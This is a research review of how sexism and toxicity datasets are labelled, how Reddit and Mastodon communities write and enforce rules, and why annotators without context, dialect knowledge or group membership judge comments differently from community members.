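Samory, Sen and colleagues asked in *Call me sexist, but* (2020) whether sexism datasets measure what psychologists mean by sexism. They started with 29 questionnaires, published between 1936 and 2015, in which people agree or disagree with statements such as "Men are better leaders than women". They removed some statements, including duplicates and those tied to a particular country or religion, and kept 764, of which 536 were sexist and 228 were not. Five crowd workers judged each statement, and the majority judgment matched the questionnaire's scoring 97% of the time. Most of the exceptions expressed benevolent sexism or sexism against men.

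A member of the team with a background in social psychology then sorted the sexist statements from seven of the questionnaires into four categories, which became a codebook for labeling tweets:

- Behavioural expectations say how women or men ought to behave, as in "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games".
- Stereotypes and comparisons say what women and men are supposedly like, such as the statement about leaders.
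- Endorsements of inequality admit that women and men are treated unequally but defend it, for example by saying that some employers should prefer men.
- Denials of inequality and rejections of feminism include the claim that feminists only want to be victims.

Questionnaires measure opinions, but a tweet can be sexist without stating one, for instance if it just calls a woman a bitch. The researchers therefore had annotators judge content and phrasing separately, and counted a tweet as sexist if either was.

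Crowd workers who had passed a test on the codebook relabeled samples from the existing datasets. Under the codebook, only 278 (41%) of 678 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labeled sexist were sexist, as were 183 (27%) of 678 of Jha and Mamidi's benevolent tweets. The researchers also collected tweets containing "call me sexist, but" and deleted the phrase before labeling, because a trial had shown that it made annotators expect sexism. About 60% of these tweets were sexist.

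Samory and colleagues conclude that most of the older tweets were mislabeled. Some clearly were, such as crude insults that were aimed at a woman on television but had nothing to do with her gender. Waseem and Hovy used a different checklist, though, so part of the difference is a disagreement about what sexism is.

To find out what models had learned, the researchers asked crowd workers to make sexist messages non-sexist with as few changes as possible. For example, "Women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". A model that detects the sexist claim should classify these sentences differently, while one that relies on "women", "men" and a comparison will classify both as sexist. The workers produced over 2,200 such edits.

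A simple model that used only individual words scored about 90% F1 on the older tweets. When the edited sentences replaced the non-sexist tweets in the test, its score fell below 70%. More complex models also lost a lot of accuracy. Training on some of the edited sentences made the models more robust without making them worse on the original tweets.

Two crude methods helped to explain the high scores. One labeled a tweet sexist if it contained any gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress", and reached a macro F1 of 0.73 on the older labels. The sexist and non-sexist tweets were largely about different topics, so a model could score well without recognizing sexism. The other method used Perspective's toxicity score and did worst on every set of tweets. Sexist tweets from the benevolent set had lower toxicity scores than non-sexist tweets from the hostile set. A forum that relied on toxicity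 scores to enforce a rule against sexism would mostly catch sexism that is rudely worded.

The questionnaire statements were the hardest test, and the best model trained on the combined data, a version of the language model BERT, reached an F1 of 0.63 on them. Newer language models would probably do better, but the relabeling result would stand because it came from human judgments. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) continues this line of work, using three large language models to compare guidelines based on psychology with those of Guest and her co-authors.

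### EXIST and the move to recording disagreement

EXIST ("sEXism Identification in Social neTworks") is a yearly contest in English and Spanish that began in 2021. Its first two editions used only text. In 2023, the organisers added a task about the author's intention and began to treat disagreement among annotators as information instead of noise (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, *Overview of EXIST 2025*, 2025). They added memes in 2024 and TikTok videos in 2025.

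EXIST now scores systems in two ways. Suppose four of a tweet's six annotators call it sexist. In the "hard" evaluation, its label is "sexist", because more than three annotators agree. In the "soft" evaluation, its label is the share of annotators who called it sexist, about 0.67, and a system does best by predicting that share. If the annotators split three to three, the soft label is 0.5, but the hard evaluation drops the tweet. Hard scores therefore leave out the most evenly split tweets, which are likely to be among the most difficult for a moderator to judge.

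*Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) achieved that year's best hard-label result on tweets with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model. The model's F1 for sexist tweets was 0.82, compared with 0.57 for calling every tweet sexist. Its macro F1 for recognising the author's intention was only 0.57.

EXIST's official measure, the Information Contrast Measure, penalises mixing up sexist and non-sexist posts more than mixing up two kinds of sexism. On its normalised scale, where a perfect system scores 1, the top scores for identifying sexist tweets were 0.84 in the hard evaluation, where systems predict what most annotators will say, and 0.67 in the soft evaluation, where they predict how annotators will split. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the soft task seems harder.

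The 2026 edition of EXIST dropped tweets and used only memes and videos. EXIST reports that 122 teams took part. Competitors also received recordings of brain activity, eye movements and heart rate from people who viewed the material, which the organisers hoped would capture unconscious reactions. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, found no clear difference between brain activity recorded for sexist memes and for other memes, though they used only linear methods and did not test the other signals. Their system won the soft ranking for sorting memes into types of sexism with a normalised score of only 0.35. It came fourth, with 0.54, on the simpler question of whether a meme is sexist.

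Recording disagreement is most informative when there are many annotators. The organisers had pairs of students, one man and one woman, label the TikTok videos. With only two annotators, the share choosing a given label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a single careless answer can turn an agreed label into a contested one.

### Posts that complain about sexism

One tweet in the EXIST data describes falling asleep on the subway and waking to find a stranger's hand on the writer's leg. EXIST's yes-or-no task counts it as sexist because the label covers tweets that describe or criticise sexism as well as those that are sexist themselves. It would not be sexist under the EDOS definition, since the writer is reporting abuse, not directing it at women. Nor would it meet the definition used by Guest and her co-authors. In the codebook of Samory and colleagues, the content categories cover only direct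 statements of a sexist opinion.

EXIST's broad label suits research on how sexism spreads and how people talk about it online, but it is a poor guide to what a moderator should remove. If 30 of every 100 tweets labeled sexist were reports or criticism, a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would still be wrong in 30% of its removals, and many of those would silence people who were objecting to sexism.

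The intention task restores the distinction by sorting sexist tweets into direct, reported and judgemental ones, though memes have only the direct and judgemental classes. Anyone who uses only the yes-or-no labels loses this information. Differences between datasets are also easy to overlook. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), which tests a system on both EDOS and EXIST, calls their yes-or-no tasks analogous. Fasulo and colleagues describe a sexist meme as one that depicts a sexist situation or "endorses" sexist behaviour, but the organisers' website uses "criticizes" instead of "endorses". Kirk and colleagues noted that the definitions in seven earlier datasets, including the first EXIST set, were inconsistent, but still combined the datasets to train a model that helped them choose comments for EDOS.

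A careful definition doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the distinctions it makes. Guest and colleagues had a separate category for counterspeech, or replies that challenge misogyny. Annotators initially applied it 188 times, but only ten cases kept the label after their meetings, too few to train on. In EDOS, where counterspeech counts as not sexist, the leading systems still labeled some of it sexist, including a complaint that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked.

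### What does a rule against sexism forbid?

Suppose a gardening forum has the rule "no sexism". A volunteer moderator, usually working alone, has to apply it using only those two words and what members have come to expect. The EDOS annotators had long guidelines with examples and edge cases, and had to pass a test of 200 comments before they could start.

Suppose a member writes that the man at the garden centre would speak only to her husband. Her post is sexist under EXIST's yes-or-no label, but a moderator who removed it would be using a rule against sexism on someone it was presumably meant to protect.

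Another member writes, "Ladies, leave the heavy pots to your husbands, you'll hurt your backs." Under EDOS this would probably count as animosity, but it is less clear whether it breaks the forum's rule. Benevolent sexism was one of the things crowd workers most often missed in the questionnaire statements, so some moderators might see only friendly advice. Others might find the post sexist but still prefer to reply rather than remove it. Kirk and colleagues also separated the question of whether a post is sexist from the question of what to do about it. For each of the 11 types of sexism, they asked their annotators separately whether platforms should remove such posts or partly hide them.

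Jokes between members are even harder to judge. The EDOS guidelines place most sexist jokes under gender stereotypes, and the annotators saw each comment without its thread or author. But Samory and colleagues cite research showing that whether people find a remark sexist depends on who says it to whom, how well they know each other and what the speaker seems to intend. A moderator who has watched two members tease each other for years knows some of this, but may still remove the joke because newcomers will read it without knowing the history.

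Gendered swearing could cause more frequent disagreements. About 19% of the sexist comments in EDOS are labeled sexist because they casually use words like "bitch" without intending to attack women. Members of a forum where everybody swears might regard "Stop being such a little bitch" as ordinary rudeness, and a model trained on EDOS would then enforce a rule that the forum doesn't have.

Researchers could measure the gap directly by labeling comments under one of these definitions and checking which ones moderators had removed for sexism. The EDOS, EXIST and Guest datasets don't allow this comparison because their labels come from annotators and don't record moderators' decisions. The Guest comments came straight from Reddit, which normally hides the text of removed comments, so moderators had presumably not removed the misogynistic ones by the time they were collected. But some may have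 stayed up only because no moderator had read them, and many of the subreddits were chosen for their misogyny, so the dataset provides little evidence about communities that forbid sexism.

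## What do online communities forbid, and how much do their norms vary?

Rules against sexism, harassment and other abuse are common on Reddit, but they make up a small share of subreddit rules. Most rules cover things such as which topics and formats posts may use and which links are allowed.

### What subreddits write down

*Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance* (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,000 English-language subreddits, drawn at random from the 10,000 most popular in November 2016. Only 523 had written rules, averaging about seven each, for a total of 3,789. The researchers read a few hundred rules to develop a list of 24 types, then classified the rest by hand. The types overlap, so a rule against publishing someone's address to harass them would count under both harassment and personal information.

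The table shows how many of the 523 subreddits had at least one rule on each of the main subjects.

| Subject of the rule | Share of subreddits with rules |
|---|---|
| Format of posts | 45% |
| Civility ("be civil", "don't be a dick") | 40% |
| Staying on topic | 39% |
| Links and outside content | 37% |
| Images | 30% |
| Sexual or graphic material | 27% |
| Advertising | 26% |
| Harassment | 24% |
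| Spam | 24% |
| Hate speech | 20% |
| Personal information | 16% |
| Reposts | 15% |
| Trolling | 10% |
| Copyright | 10% |
| Spoilers | 8% |
| Politics | 4% |

Many subreddits ask for civility, but usually in one rule among several. At most 15% of the 3,789 rules cover civility, harassment, hate speech or trolling.

A later collection gives nearly the same figure. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, recovered 10,183 archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, dating from 2011 to 2023, and used a language model to sort the rules into 12 categories. Rules on harassment, civility and hate speech account for 16% of the entries, and rules against off-topic or low-effort posts for 24%. These shares are approximate, since the model's labels matched those chosen by most of the three human coders on only 67% of a test sample. The coders agreed with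 each other only slightly more often, so the rules seem hard to sort.

The less common rules tend to depend on a community's subject. Among subreddits with rules, Fiesler and colleagues found copyright rules in 56% of those about art and spoiler rules in 44% of those about entertainment. Two-thirds of the political ones had a rule against hate speech, but the sample included only 17 political subreddits, and some of those had no rules. Some rules fit no general category, such as r/otterable's requirement that every post contain otters. Only 3% of the rules appeared verbatim in more than one subreddit.

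*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) covers 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities that account for more than 67% of Reddit's content. It also examines what members wrote about how their communities were run. The rules most strongly associated with favourable comments concerned who may take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity. This association doesn't show that such rules make members happier. But when the researchers followed communities over time, opinions of their governance improved right after a new rule, though the improvement faded after six months.

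### How the rulebooks grew

In 2010, the only visible rule in r/sports was a request not to downvote opinions one disagreed with. Van Koevering and colleagues found that having so few rules was once common. They sorted subreddits into seven groups by which rules they combined, including a "minimalist" group with few rules of any kind. Of the subreddits whose rules first appear in the archive in 2011, 2012 or 2013, between 37% and 51% were minimalist, depending on the year. From 2016, new subreddits increasingly started with a set of rules, usually about civility or about topic and format.

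The groups of subreddits differ widely in what their rules cover. In the "basic civility" group, 88% of subreddits had a rule on harassment or civility, and other rules were uncommon. In the "content curation" group, all subreddits had rules on format and 94% had rules on staying on topic.

Van Koevering and colleagues describe the growth of rules as irreversible, which seems too strong, since they counted 796 one-month moves towards lighter regulation as well as 1,160 towards heavier regulation. Still, communities keep making rules about new subjects. Some subreddits now restrict AI-generated posts, and *AI Rules?* (2024) surveyed over 300,000 public subreddits in 2023 and again in 2024 to track these rules. People building a dataset of toxic comments in 2017 could hardly have anticipated them.

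### Three levels of norms

Written rules cover only what moderators have chosen to announce. To find the norms that moderators enforce, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues studied the comments that moderators removed from Reddit (*The Internet's Hidden Rules*, 2018). Between May 2016 and March 2017, the researchers saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones Reddit displayed as "[removed]". They excluded automated notices. They also excluded replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete a whole branch of a conversation at once. This left 2.8 million removed comments from the 100 subreddits with the most removals.

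The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 100 subreddits, using its removed comments and an equal number that its moderators had left up. They then ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment to predict whether each subreddit would have removed it. They didn't group the comments by content because that would mostly have grouped them by topic, since a rude comment in a basketball subreddit is still about basketball.

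Next, they grouped subreddits whose classifiers made similar predictions. This produced six groups of between 3 and 43 subreddits, while four subreddits resembled no others and stood alone. The researchers looked for norms at three levels:

- Macro norms apply almost everywhere. The evidence for them came from comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove.
- Meso norms apply within a group of subreddits. For each group, the researchers calculated the share of its classifiers that would remove a comment, divided this by the share outside the group, and kept the top 1% of comments.
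- Micro norms apply in one subreddit. The researchers found them with the same ratio, treating the subreddit as a group of one.

Software sorted the selected comments into topics. Three people read ten comments from each topic and tried to name the norm that the comments broke. They succeeded for 68 of 100 topics and ended up with 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms. These are some of them:

| Level | Where | What moderators remove |
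|---|---|---|
| Macro | Nearly all 100 subreddits | Personal attacks, misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic abuse, pornographic links, abuse of moderators |
| Meso | r/science, r/AskHistorians and 20 others | Jokes, personal reactions |
| Meso | r/Overwatch and five others, mostly about games | Personal anecdotes, links to illegal live streams |
| Meso | r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool | Comments that only say thanks, hostility towards Muslims and immigrants |
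| Micro | r/AskReddit | Wikipedia links offered as a source |
| Micro | r/askscience | High-school science theories, diet advice |
| Micro | r/creepyPMs | Arguing with the person who posted |

A toxicity model should catch many violations of the macro norms, but most of the meso and micro norms concern comments that hardly anyone would call toxic. Chandrasekharan and colleagues give the example of "Thank you so much for sharing this," a polite comment that some subreddits remove. They suggest that people following a long discussion may see such comments as noise.

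The evidence is strongest for the macro norms. The classifiers' average F1 of 0.71 is modest, because half the comments in the data had been removed and labelling every comment as removed would have scored 0.67. Individual classifiers' errors matter less when 96 classifiers agree. But the meso and micro norms depend on differences between classifiers, and some of those differences may be classification errors.

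A few results look like mistakes. For example, the researchers list "excessive hedging" as a violation in a group of 43 subreddits that includes r/funny and r/nba. Their example is a mild reply about what somebody meant, and moderators may have removed it because it was part of an argument they wanted to end. The researchers couldn't check because they didn't have the surrounding conversations.

They also conclude that most of Reddit doesn't treat hostility towards immigrants as a violation. Their example comment calls immigrants "rubbish" but contains no slur. Because the classifiers relied on words and short phrases, they may have failed to predict that other subreddits would remove the comment too.

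### Unwritten norms and unenforced rules

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most of the norms they identified had no counterpart in the written rules. For example, moderators of r/AskReddit removed Wikipedia links and references to historical events, although no written rule forbade either.

Some rules can't be inferred from removals. A subreddit may forbid spoilers, but if nobody posts any, moderators have none to remove. Counting rules doesn't show how often moderators use them either. In a subreddit with one rule about civility and six about formatting, moderators might still spend most of their time on rude comments.

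Some rules also serve purposes other than solving internal problems. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and servers on networks such as Mastodon. These leaders used rules to settle disputes and manage growth, but also to show other communities that theirs was legitimate or to set it apart from similar ones. A community may therefore have a rule against hate speech partly because of how it wants outsiders to see it, even if its moderators seldom need the rule.

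A missing rule is equally hard to interpret. Reddit's platform policy forbids threats, harassment and bullying everywhere, so the lack of a subreddit rule against them doesn't mean the subreddit permits them. Van Koevering and colleagues found that after Reddit banned a number of subreddits in June 2020, communities became less likely to adopt hate speech and harassment rules that others already had. They attribute this to Reddit doing more of this moderation itself. If so, counts of written rules underestimate how widely Reddit communities reject abuse.

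### How much toxicity do communities tolerate?

Communities that all forbid abuse can still differ in how much rudeness they tolerate. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, used Perspective to measure this in political subreddits between April 2017 and February 2018. They counted a comment as toxic if it scored above 0.5, and defined a community's norm as the share of toxic comments among those left up. In 65 subreddits, this share varied by no more than two percentage points over at least three months and differed from the average for political subreddits by more than two points.

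In r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with an average of 22.2% across political subreddits in the same months. In r/uncensorednews, the share was 14.3 percentage points above the average for its period. Using Perspective there with the same threshold would probably have flagged more than a third of the comments that moderators had left up.

All 65 subreddits mainly discussed politics, so the topic doesn't explain these differences. According to *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), political discussion is less toxic in non-political subreddits than in political ones.

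New members join all the time, so something must keep these levels stable. Polite people might choose polite communities, or newcomers might adjust before their first comment, learn from the reactions they get, or leave if they don't fit in. Rajadesingan and colleagues estimated each effect by comparing newcomers' comments with those of people who didn't join, with the newcomers' own comments elsewhere the month before, and with their later comments.

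Newcomers to r/NeutralPolitics made most of their adjustment before their first comment there. They had already been 2.9 percentage points less toxic elsewhere than people who didn't join, and their first comments in the subreddit were a further 13.2 points less toxic than their own earlier comments in other political subreddits. Later learning and people leaving had no clear effect. In r/uncensorednews, newcomers' first comments were 10.4 points more toxic than their earlier comments elsewhere.

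These changes did not carry over to other communities. After joining r/NeutralPolitics, people were as toxic in other political subreddits as before. The users who changed their tone between r/RoastMe and r/ToastMe fit this pattern, and so does a study of vocabulary. In *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*, Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) predicted the words people use in a subreddit. Predictions based only on the other subreddits those people had used were much worse than predictions that included the community's own language. People conformed most in specialised communities with strict moderation.

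The size of the adjustment in political subreddits is less certain because Rajadesingan and colleagues could not recover 57% of removed comments. Moderation bots had probably deleted most of these within seconds. If a bot in a strict subreddit deleted a newcomer's rude first attempt, the data might contain only the politer second one, which would exaggerate how much the newcomer had adjusted.

A low share of toxic comments can come from strict moderators as well as from polite members. Votes gave little sign of what members wanted, because the correlation between a comment's toxicity and its score from upvotes and downvotes was almost zero (0.03).

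### Outside Reddit

Rules about abuse make up a larger share of the rules on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers whose members can mostly talk to each other, than on Reddit. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) used a language model to assign topics to 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers in *Federating Governance*. Hate speech accounted for 18% of the topics assigned, harassment for 12% and illegal content for 10%. The paper presents these figures as percentages of servers, but they add up to 100 across all topics, so they are presumably shares of topics. These three subjects were prominent on servers of every size. Staying on topic, one of the most common subjects on Reddit, accounted for less than 2%.

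The difference probably reflects what the communities are for. A subreddit usually exists to discuss one thing, while many Mastodon servers host whatever their members want to talk about. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a ban on hate speech as part of the minimum that servers expect of each other. Servers can cut off connections with one another, so a server without such a ban risks isolating its members.

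Mastodon servers differ in what they allow. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) examined 697 servers and found that 17.5% allowed every type of activity on the researchers' list and 24% explicitly allowed spam. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) describes some servers that forbid sexually explicit material, some that permit it behind a content warning, and others that exist for it. A model trained to detect explicit posts would be useful to a server that forbids them, but on a server devoted to them it would flag posts that belong there.

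Evidence from other platforms is thinner. Kiene and colleagues report that leaders on Fandom, a site that hosts fan-written encyclopedias, often make rules about article content, since the site exists to produce good articles. Muralidharan and colleagues cite research finding that sexually objectifying comments on the streaming service Twitch were common in the most popular channels but rare in less popular ones. That finding is about what viewers wrote, though, and the channels may have had the same rules. Van Koevering and colleagues warn against applying their Reddit results to Discord, Facebook or Wikipedia, which divide authority differently.

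### Does almost everyone forbid abuse?

There is a good case that online communities largely agree on forbidding abuse, which favours a general toxicity model. The best evidence is Reddit's macro norms, which were inferred from removed comments and include norms against personal attacks and slurs. Written rules give weaker support. Among the subreddits with rules that Fiesler and colleagues studied, only 40% had a rule on civility and 24% had one on harassment. These figures probably understate the agreement, because a subreddit can leave harassment to Reddit's platform policy. Mastodon's administrators, who have no company above them, also put hate speech and harassment at the top of their lists.

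Rules on harassment and civility are also stable. In the archived rule pages, Van Koevering and colleagues found that these rules changed less often than any others except those on off-topic and low-effort posts. A new forum could therefore reasonably start with a general model that flags slurs and direct personal attacks and expect most of its moderators to agree with many of the flags.

Such a model would leave most of Reddit's written rules unenforced, because about five-sixths of them concern something else. It would also need different thresholds in different communities. Even if r/NeutralPolitics and r/uncensorednews had both had a rule requiring respect, their members would have been used to very different conversations.

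Van Koevering and colleagues acknowledge that two communities with identical entries in the dataset may enforce different norms. r/RoastMe forbids "bullying" and "hating", so a researcher could count it as a community with a civility rule.

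## Why do outside annotators and community members judge the same words differently?

An outside annotator and a community member may disagree about whether a comment is acceptable for three main reasons. The annotator may not have seen the rest of the conversation, may misread language that members use among themselves, or may differ from the members in background and beliefs. There is good evidence that all three affect labels, but most of it compares annotators with and without context, or one demographic group with another. Very little compares a community's members with outsiders.

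### What the previous comment changes

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia talk pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment it replied to. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't. For example, "Great argument!" sounds like praise on its own, but it was a reply to a comment calling somebody "inherently stupid".

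When few comments are toxic, two sets of labels can agree on 95% of comments and still disagree on most of the ones a moderator would care about. Here, only 5.2% of the labels changed, but annotators without context called 11 comments toxic, annotators with context called 16 toxic, and only seven comments were on both lists. If the labels made in context are correct, the labels made without it have a precision of 7/11, or 0.64, and a recall of 7/16, or 0.44. These counts are tiny, and some labels probably changed just because different people were judging.

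On Twitter, context mostly made messages look less abusive. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets from the Founta et al. dataset twice, about three months apart. Annotators called 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone, but only 10% when they saw the preceding tweets.

Much of the difference came from swearing. In one exchange, someone jokes about phoning a person who may be "fucking ignoring" an email, and a second user plays along with "I'm fucking hanging up now." The correlation between containing a swear word and being labeled abusive was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it.

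When annotators saw the context, they found the lowest share of abuse, 6%, in tweets with more than five earlier tweets in the thread, compared with 12% in tweets with one. But annotators also found less abuse in the long threads when they saw the tweets alone (14% against 20%), so the length of the context explains only part of the difference.

It isn't clear why context raised perceived toxicity on Wikipedia and lowered it on Twitter. One possibility is that Wikipedia editors usually write politely, so an outsider is more likely to miss sarcasm than to mistake a joke between friends for abuse. Results for news comments were closer to those for Twitter. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, showed new annotators 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, each with the comment before it. Compared with the original labels,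 the share of annotators who found a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for 10%. The yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%.

A changed label does not always mean that the context mattered. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) reviewed the 1,070 tweets in the Twitter data whose labels had changed. A single researcher judged that the context was needed in 55% of these cases (about 590 tweets, or 7% of the whole set), that annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds in 31%, and that the remaining 14% were unclear.

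These percentages probably understate how much a community's members know that an annotator doesn't. An annotator can't tell from the previous comment that the person in the photo asked to be insulted, that two members have teased each other for years, or that the forum has a rule about paid shills. Pavlopoulos and his co-authors acknowledge that they tested a narrow kind of context. They had tried showing annotators more of the thread, but the annotators tended to ignore it.

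Annotators who read the whole thread can still disagree. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), native speakers of six languages labeled just under 3,000 Reddit comments inside their threads. The researchers examined apparent disagreements and found that many were defensible readings of the same comment rather than mistakes.

### Why context did little for classifiers

Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested whether several classifiers do better when they read the context, as one would expect if context changes labels. They used 10,000 Wikipedia comments labeled in context and 10,000 others labeled without it, and measured how often a model gives a toxic comment a higher score than a non-toxic one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Perspective reached 79% when given only the comment and 82% when the researchers added the previous comment before it, a difference that was not statistically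 significant. A version of BERT reached 76% without the previous comment and between 73% and 75% with it.

The researchers' explanation is that comments whose toxicity depends on context are too rare for a model to learn from, and that mistakes on them have little effect on its overall performance. The later experiment by Xenos and colleagues supports this. Giving Perspective the previous comment made no visible difference across all 10,000 news comments, but it clearly reduced the error on comments where context had moved the share of "toxic" votes by at least 20 percentage points.

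On the Twitter data, BERT's macro F1 was 0.89 when the annotators and the model both saw single tweets, and about 0.76 when both also saw the preceding tweets. Menini and colleagues checked that the smaller number of abusive examples didn't cause the drop. The drop doesn't show that context confused the model, because the labels had changed too. The single-tweet task may have been easier, since a model could do well on it by looking for swear words.

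Later results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists three earlier studies in which adding titles or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, but notes that generic context often has no effect on performance or lowers it. Current language models can easily read a whole thread, but if the people who labelled a test set saw only isolated comments, using the thread will do little to raise a model's score and may even lower it.

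### Dialect

African-American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and annotators who don't speak it may misread it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that features of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same tendency in all five.

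A higher rate of flags doesn't by itself show a higher rate of errors, because the two groups of tweets may have differed in content as well as dialect. Another result from Sap and his co-authors is more informative. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The words were the same, so the difference must have come from how people read them. The new labels may still not have matched what speakers of the dialect would have said, since some annotators may only have been wary of seeming prejudiced.

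Words that name a group can also raise a model's toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" got a high toxicity score in Jigsaw's own early tests. This can happen when identity words appear disproportionately often in the abusive training examples.

Some software in use in 2025 still had the dialect problem. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African-American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Toxic-bert is an older model, so this is evidence about what people still use rather than about newer systems.

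Developers now train chatbots with reward models, which score possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African-American English than for texts in mainstream white English. They also often gave the African-American texts lower scores. This evidence is indirect because it concerns preferences rather than toxicity labels, but it suggests that newer training methods don't automatically remove the bias.

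### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

Reclaimed language, meaning slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostile intent, is hard to judge from text alone because hostile and friendly uses can look identical. A well-known example is drag performers, who often trade mock insults. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. This comparison ranks accounts and doesn't measure how often Perspective was wrong. It may also reflect how politely some white nationalists write, which is a different weakness of toxicity scores.

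*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports error rates. The researchers used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay men and women respectively. At least five members of the targeted group had judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. The majority judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. The researchers then tested four general-purpose language models, four models built for moderation, and Perspective.

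The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, an openly available moderation model, flagged every reclaimed post.

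These figures have limitations. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, and the researchers counted its "harmful request" label as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. The models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The labels collected for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) are a bigger problem, because members of the same group often disagreed on them. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The systems also did best on the slur with the highest agreement and worst on the one with the lowest. When people barely agree, even a perfect reader of the posts couldn't closely match their majority vote. Some of what looks like a model's failure to understand Black users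 may therefore be noise in the labels.

Perspective and WildGuard also scored the text alone, whereas the annotators assumed that its author belonged to the group. Models do much better when they are given information about the speaker. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2026), models received a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in the slur used and the poster's demographics. The larger models' decisions came close to those of 1,854 human participants, although biases remained. An earlier audit, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised norms about who may use a reclaimed slur.

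GPT-4o did poorly in Chance and Chang's test when given only the posts, so missing information seems to explain a good part of the failure. But a platform usually doesn't know a user's race or sexuality, and collecting that information for moderation would raise privacy concerns. Moderators of small forums often know these things because members have talked about themselves for years.

Even a friendly sentence can be hard to classify if it contains a slur. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania describes a test by its researchers Fasching and Lelkes that included sentences saying that all members of a group, named by a slur, "are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation model from Mistral treated the slur as harmful, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Neither approach is right for every community. Many moderators would remove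 that sentence if a stranger posted it, even with kind intentions.

### Repeating an insult to object to it

Counterspeech, which challenges hateful or abusive speech, often has to repeat what it challenges. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who writes "He called my sister a cow, and you all laughed" repeats an insult without insulting anybody.

Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gligorić and co-authors (2024) as evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech as hateful. The leading systems in the 2023 sexism contest also labeled some counterspeech as sexist. It is unclear how often models from 2025 and 2026 make this mistake.

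*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) cites research in which both algorithms and ordinary users disproportionately flagged posts that described personal experiences of racial discrimination. When Black users saw such posts suppressed, their sense of belonging weakened. Missing context can't fully explain the flagging, because people who write about suffering discrimination usually make that clear in the post. Some readers may be reacting to the subject, or may not want it raised at all.

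### Do annotators' beliefs and backgrounds matter?

Annotators' beliefs are related to how they judge toxicity. In 2022, Sap and colleagues compared annotators' ratings with their answers to a questionnaire on racist beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African-American English as more toxic. If such annotators form the majority, their votes can leave real abuse unlabeled and mark harmless dialect as toxic in the same dataset.

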